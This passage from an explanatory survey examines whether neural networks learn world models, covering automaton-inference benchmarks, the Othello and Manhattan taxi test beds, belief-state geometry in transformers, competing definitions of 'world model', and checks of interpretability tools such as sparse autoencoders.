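The models made several kinds of errors. In regular expressions, the notation for these languages, $+$ means "or" and $*$ means any number of repetitions, including none. The expression $a^*(a+b)(a+b)^*a$ describes all strings of at least two tokens that end in $a$. One model misread it as all strings that end in $a$, which wrongly includes the single token $a$. Another model correctly described a language as strings ending in $ab$, but then built a DFA for strings ending in $ba$.

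When a model's direct answer was wrong, the researchers offered up to three hints: first strings that the DFA classified wrongly, then the faulty stage of the reasoning, and finally the exact error. On easy problems, the first hint fixed 57 to 85 per cent of the failures, depending on the model, and the later hints fixed the rest. On difficult problems, 39 to 54 per cent remained unsolved after all three. A large DFA may need more than a local repair, because correcting one transition can leave other errors in place.

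Shelat and colleagues graded each answer by running the DFA on all strings of up to six tokens and 2,000 random longer ones, then inspecting it by hand. A state-by-state comparison with the true automaton would have shown for certain whether the answer was correct.

### Inferring an automaton from examples

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, sampled random DFAs with three states and three tokens. In one task, the prompt contains 30 tokens, each followed by a 1 if the DFA accepts the sequence so far and a 0 if it doesn't, except that the model has to supply the last label. For example, if the language is all strings with an even number of $a$s, the sequence $abca$ with its labels is a0b0c0a1.

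The baselines for the language models include n-gram predictors, which look for earlier occurrences of the most recent symbols and copy what came next. Another baseline checks every three-state DFA and takes a vote among those that fit the examples. This second baseline sometimes gets the answer wrong, because 30 tokens don't always determine it.

| Predictor | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Vote among all matching DFAs | 96.4% |
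| 6-gram | 93.5% |
| GPT-5, no explanation of the problem | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told that the language has a three-state DFA | 96.7% |
| GPT-5, same problem described as rooms joined by portals | 96.6% |

On this task, GPT-5 seems to have had trouble mainly with recognising the kind of problem, rather than with working out the particular automaton. Without an explanation, the August 2025 version did worse than a simple n-gram. When it knew what kind of rule to look for, it did as well as the exhaustive search, which has the same information. These results suggest a narrower conclusion than that of Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely novel language problems.

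GPT-5 did worse on a task without intermediate labels. Given 30 accepted strings of ten tokens, it had to complete a new five-token prefix so that the DFA would accept the result. It succeeded 77.9 per cent of the time without an explanation and 87.5 per cent with the description of rooms, compared with 91.7 per cent for the 6-gram and 100 per cent for the exhaustive search. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 automata in each task, and the scores exclude answers that the researchers' program couldn't read.

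The n-grams' success also shows that many random automata are easy to predict without tracking the state. In some, a short run of tokens leads to the same state whatever came before. Testers can rule out this shortcut by choosing automata without such runs, for example one that adds up its tokens modulo 3.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

Searching the web for a problem, as Shelat and colleagues did, can reveal a copy but can't prove that none exists. Sampling a new automaton for every question is safer. In the benchmark RegBench, as *ZeroS* (2026) describes it, each problem uses a new automaton with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 tokens, and provides 10 to 20 example strings. Sampling offers less protection when the automata are very small. Gupta and colleagues count only 78,786 three-state DFAs of the kind they use, and some of these are textbook examples.

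Samiei and colleagues renamed the states and tokens, which prevents a model from relying on familiar words. The model could still rely on memory of a familiar structure such as parity, which stays the same when the tokens are "red" and "fast". Using new structures guards against this.

For real rule systems, a tester can directly measure what a model remembers by leaving the rules out of the prompt. In *RFCLLM*, Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the state machines of 16 network protocols. The prompt contained a transition table, specification passages selected by an expert, specification passages selected by a language model, or no information about the protocol. The models did substantially better with the table than with the original prose, so reading the specification was a major source of error.

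### Finding the cause of a failure

Even with the table, the models in Chen and colleagues' study had trouble listing every route between two states. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning over several steps, but they also limited each answer to 1,000 tokens. In the protocol PPP, a pair of states has 33 routes between them on average, and a route contains about 12 state names and conditions. A complete answer would therefore contain about 400 names and conditions, many of them phrases, and would often exceed the limit.

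By changing one feature of a test at a time, a tester can separate such causes.

| Result | Likely cause of the failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong on single transitions, even in a short prompt | The model misreads the rules |
| Right on single transitions, but wrong late in a long run even with the true state supplied | The model can't reliably find the right rule in a long conversation |
| Right with the true state supplied, but wrong without it | The model loses track of the state |
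| Right only with a higher token limit or a freer answer format | The output requirements are too strict |

Asking for every intermediate state also helps, because it shows where the first error occurs. *TempoBench* (2025) asks for the input, output and resulting state at each transition. This may itself improve the answer, though, since the model has to write down the states. Testers should also report timeouts and unreadable answers separately, because studies score such problems differently. Shelat and colleagues count timeouts as failures, while Gupta and colleagues ignore unreadable answers.

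### Models that can run code

An ordinary program solves each of Dong and colleagues' tasks in less than a millisecond, while the language models took between 10 seconds and six minutes on average. A model that can run code could copy the transition table into a short program and avoid nearly all execution errors. Its success would show that it could translate the rules into a correct program, but not that its network could track the state. Researchers studying the network should therefore test the model without tools, although testing with them is fine for someone who only wants a correct answer.

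Tools also let a model infer rules by experiment. *RevengeBench* (2026) gives language-model agents a sandboxed Linux computer and asks them to reconstruct hidden programs that play five games, including poker and BattleSnake. In the passive version, an agent sees only recorded games. In the active version, it can also design experiments and use the results to revise its reconstruction, much as Angluin's L* algorithm chooses its own queries. Because the reconstruction is a program, a tester can run it on new cases without examining the network.

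## What a test-bed result says about models of the real world

People often cite results from the Othello and taxi networks in arguments about chatbots. Some argue that because a network trained only on moves came to encode the board, a language model trained on text probably encodes the world. Others argue that because a network could predict legal turns almost perfectly without a complete map, a chatbot's fluent answers are no evidence that it knows anything about the world.

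Both arguments rely on two assumptions. The first, construct validity, is that a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the problem of construct validity for language model benchmarks, and the earlier sections examined it for each kind of test. The second, external validity, is that a result from the network researchers tested also applies to the network people want to know about.

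### What one pass or one failure establishes

OthelloGPT disproves the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics. Editing the board state encoded in the network changed its predictions to match the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board. Therefore, at least one network trained this way represents the board state and uses it to make predictions.

The taxi networks trained on shortest routes show that a model can predict well without having recovered the rules. Their top predictions were almost always legal, but they failed at least nine in ten compression tests, and their activations contained only parts of the street map.

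These conclusions are compatible, and neither shows how often large models learn to track the state of their subject. Estimating that would require a representative sample of models and subjects. Researchers instead chose Othello and Manhattan because their rules are easy to compute, and results vary even between board games. OthelloGPT uses the board state it encodes, but most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models apparently don't use the board state that a probe can read from them.

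### What an extension has to assume

Extending the Othello result to a language model requires the doubtful assumption that text covers its subject about as well as random games cover Othello. The networks that passed the output tests, or came closest, had trained on random legal moves, while those trained on tournament games and shortest routes did badly. Text is more like expert play, because people write for a purpose and leave out what their readers already know. But text has an advantage over game transcripts because it can include the rules themselves. Thousands of web pages explain that bishops move diagonally, for example. A test bed that consists only of moves can't show how much such explanations help.

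The assumption that the architecture doesn't matter has better support, since Yuan and Søgaard trained seven different language models on Othello and all of them learned to predict legal moves. But a deployed chatbot is further trained to follow instructions, which may change how its internal representations affect its answers.

The effect of scale is harder to predict. A small network's failure may disappear in a larger one, as it largely did for the transformer in the chess comparison described earlier. But a large language model also has to represent far more subjects, and for most of them it has much less data than the 20 million games OthelloGPT was trained on.

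Generalizing from the taxi failure requires similar assumptions. If those networks failed because the shortest routes they were trained on had too little variety, a model trained on more varied data might not fail in the same way.

Finally, the world must have states that a network could track. In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly. Most subjects people write about lack this property, and small changes to the corridor show why it matters.

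| What the test beds leave out | Example in the corridor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One token in 100 is wrong | A recorded walk may seem to pass through a wall, so legality no longer has a yes-or-no answer |
| Hidden information | The starting position is unknown | Several positions may fit the same walk |
| Unbounded state | There is no right-hand wall | No finite transition table is enough |
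| Changing rules | A wall moves during the walk | The model has to work out which rules apply now |
| Language about the world | A witness describes the walk and leaves parts out | The model has to interpret the words as well as follow the walker |

Researchers have relaxed some of these restrictions one at a time. A network trained on nested brackets, where the state is unbounded, made no mistakes on its training strings but still accepted an unbalanced string. Another network learned the rules of two versions of Othello, and combined its predictions for the two when the moves were consistent with either game. When some information is hidden, the correct internal state has to be defined differently.

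### When the state is hidden

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that the observer can't see. Suppose the walker in the corridor is equally likely to start at any of the five positions and chooses at random among the legal moves. An observer who sees only the tokens can't always know the position, but can calculate how probable each position is.

Let the row vector $\eta$ contain these probabilities. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a walker at position $i$ produces $x$ and moves to position $j$. After seeing $x$, the observer's new probabilities are

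$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the first token is R, the walker can't have started at position 5. A walker at position 1 chooses R half the time, and one at positions 2, 3 or 4 chooses it a third of the time. Multiplying these chances by the initial probability of 0.2 gives 0.1 for position 1 and 0.067 for each of the other three, a total of 0.3. The observer divides each product by 0.3 and assigns the result to the next position to the right.

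| Tokens seen | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| R S | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The S doesn't move the walker, but it makes position 5 more likely, because a walker at the wall stays put half the time, compared with a third of the time elsewhere. The same four positions are possible after R and after R S, so the same continuations are legal. A compression test based on legality would treat the two sequences as equivalent, even though the probability that the next move is R is 0.26 after R and 0.23 after R S. An ideal predictor therefore has to track the whole distribution over positions, which is the belief state in this setting.

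In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models with three to five states. They then looked for a linear map from the networks' activations to an ideal observer's belief state. For one of the hidden Markov models, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A two-dimensional projection of the network's 64 final-layer activations closely reproduced this fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

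Another of their models produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers found this structure only when they combined the activations from all the layers, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed it.

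These results show that a transformer can encode uncertainty about a hidden state, but Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses anything like the formula to update its beliefs. They also point out that a board game or a natural language would have more states than a layer has activations, so a network could keep only a compressed version of its beliefs.

Another limit would remain even with a much larger network. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same strings, so the strings determine which sequences of past symbols have different futures, but not which hidden process generated them. If two situations in the world never produce different text, that text contains no training signal for distinguishing them.

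### What counts as a world model

Some of the disagreement about language models comes from the term "world model" itself. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg propose a definition that researchers can test. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the input that a network receives, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to a chosen layer. The layer contains a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ such that

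$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In OthelloGPT, $g$ is a linear probe and $\varphi(w)$ is the board. Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same information directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no such function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs.

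An encoding of the walker's position in the original corridor isn't learned in this sense, for the reason given in an earlier section. It can still be emergent, because the ideal output probabilities are the same at positions 2, 3 and 4.

The condition on inputs matters for language models because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Other researchers have used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that it would take more work to show that the networks learned these representations, since the word counts may already supply them.

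They also discuss a network trained on real text that comes closer to meeting the definition. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at another it wrote negative ones. This is direct evidence from natural text, but it concerns only one feature of the writer's state of mind. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that researchers can hope to find at most local world models in general-purpose systems.

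Their definition covers how a network represents states, but not whether it represents the effects of actions. It also excludes a table that lists the correct board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, although such a table would pass every test of outputs. The compression and distinction tests measure only whether a network's outputs are consistent, regardless of how it works, so a network can have a world model by one definition but not the other.

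### From a board to understanding

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, wrote in his 2023 letter *Does AI Understand the World* that large language models build models of the world complex enough that they understand it "to some extent". He called the Othello work a compelling demonstration that they build such models. He acknowledged that whether they understand the world is a philosophical question, because there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

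The Othello researchers made a narrower claim. In his account of the experiment for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that has been hearing about a game. He describes the crow's representation of the game as interpretable and controllable, but takes no position on whether the crow understands what it hears.

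Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, examines how far Ng's inference can go. Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so both can answer every question about that map. Each then receives a complete report on a new layout of the same places. One system draws a new map from the report, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference.

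By this argument, the edits to OthelloGPT's board show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose informative experiments, or remember a new rule later. Training produced the board representation, but the trained network is separate from the process that trained it. Wu doesn't accuse Ng of claiming these further abilities, and accepts his conclusion if "understanding" means only the demonstrated use of the board. The example of the two systems proves that a system can use a map without being able to make one, but it doesn't show how often the two abilities occur together.

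Ng's inference also extends from a network trained on moves to networks trained on language. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that people often confuse two questions here: whether a language model has learned the regularities of human language, and whether this gives it an understanding of the world that the language describes. The two questions hardly differ in Othello, because the transcript determines the board position. A newspaper archive contains errors, omissions and fiction, so a model could predict its text well without knowing which parts are true.

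### Rules of thumb

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, reviewed the same evidence in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The original nonlinear probes didn't impress her, but the later linear ones did, especially after she and her collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that OthelloGPT's encoding of the board affects its predictions. She doubts that the encoding is abstract or easy to use for answering questions, two other properties she expects of a world model.

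She bases this on evidence that OthelloGPT combines many local rules. She compares these rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, and contrasts them with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She argues that such rules can't easily adapt to a new situation, such as Othello on a 10×10 board. This prediction is reasonable, but the network has no tokens for the additional squares, so testing it would require further training, and the result would also depend on how the network learns.

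Nor does every accurate model have to be compact, since any map of Manhattan has to store each street separately.

Mitchell concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models. Quanta Magazine goes further and reports that today's generative AI systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models. Much of the evidence Mitchell cites for such heuristics comes from OthelloGPT and studies of arithmetic and route planning. Extending that evidence to everything a large language model does requires the same kind of assumptions about data, architecture and scale as Ng's more optimistic conclusion.

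### Several capacities instead of one model

Beckmann and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether a network has a world model and instead study the separate capacities it uses. In the taxi task, these include representing the streets, tracking the current position, and choosing turns that lead towards the destination. A comparison of two networks trained on random walks, a wide one with 1,600 activations per layer and a narrow one with 384, shows why the distinction is useful.

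| Measure | Wide network | Narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Next intersections found by the street probes | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 77.5% |

The wide network has the better map by the first two measures, but the narrow one navigates better. Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to the narrow network tracking its position more reliably, since it confuses one intersection with another only about a third as often. The narrow network also trained for longer, so its width may not be the cause. Reporting only whether each network has a world model would leave out this difference.

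The capacities also developed at different times. In the training run the researchers followed, the network learned which turns were legal and which direction led to the destination before it could locate itself precisely. Nobody has a comparable list of capacities to look for in a language model, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what worlds more complex than a finite street map would require.

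### Checking interpretability tools

Researchers can also use test beds to check whether their tools for examining networks give the right answers. This use requires much weaker assumptions about language models.

One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a list of activations $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that represents a feature, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, in the hope that each will match something a person can recognise. The method is attractive for language models because it needs no labels, but nobody has a list of the features it should find there.

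In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) made such a list for board games, with 768 properties for chess, one for each kind of piece on each square, and 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on each game's network and gave them two scores based on F1, which combines precision and recall. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each property and averaged the results. For reconstruction, they rebuilt the board from the features that indicated a property with at least 95 per cent precision. These are the best scores for each method.

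| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features detect a piece only in certain situations. A feature that is active only when a knight is on f3 and a pawn is on g2 always indicates the knight correctly, but misses every other position with a knight on f3. Such a feature lowers coverage but can still help reconstruct the complete board.

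The probes show that nearly all the information is present in the activations, so the autoencoders are responsible for what is missing. Researchers often can't make this check in a language model, so an autoencoder's failure to find a feature for some concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that doubling the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192 improved the board scores but made no difference on the usual measures of quality.

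These answers describe the game, but the network may represent the board differently, as OthelloGPT did when it encoded discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activations only before White's moves. They acknowledge that their lists of features may omit others that matter.

Cao and colleagues later used OthelloGPT to test whether researchers could detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They calculated a score from how far the activations shifted between consecutive moves. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they calculated the score from an autoencoder's features instead, the best of eight designs reached about 75 per cent. The scores of legal and illegal moves still overlapped considerably, so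 the detector would be unreliable for judging a single move.

The taxi network provides a similar check on editing methods. A linear probe read the current intersection with 98.1 per cent accuracy, almost as well as the average activations did. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to change the encoded position, the network chose the correct turn at most 59 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they used the averages. A direction that works well for reading a state may therefore work poorly for changing it.

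Applying these lessons to a language model means assuming that a tool that works on a board game will also work on a network with far more features, and it may not. A tool's failure on a board game is more informative than its success, because if it misses half the properties of a chessboard, researchers have good reason to expect omissions in a more complicated network.

### A worked judgement

Suppose a delivery company wants to use a large language model to direct its drivers around Manhattan. Its engineers read that a taxi network trained on random walks encodes its position and uses it to choose turns, and they count this as a pass. They also read that a network trained on shortest routes failed 90 per cent of its compression tests. The table shows what they can conclude about their own model from these results.

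| Claim about the company's model | After the pass | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training could have given it a street map | Warranted, as a possibility | Still possible |
| It has a street map | Not warranted | Not warranted |
| It has no street map | Not warranted | Not warranted |
| Its good directions on ordinary trips prove that it has a map | Not warranted | Not warranted, because the failed network is a counterexample |
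| It will give illegal directions after a detour | Not warranted | Not warranted, but worth testing |
| It could learn a new city's streets from drivers' reports | Not warranted | Not warranted |

The engineers can learn much more by testing the model itself, since they have the true street map. If they test a random sample of 300 trips with detours, like those their drivers will make, and find no illegal directions, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such trips would contain one. They should also test long trips with several detours separately, because the random-walk network made most of its errors late in long rides, and an average over all trips could hide a similar weakness.
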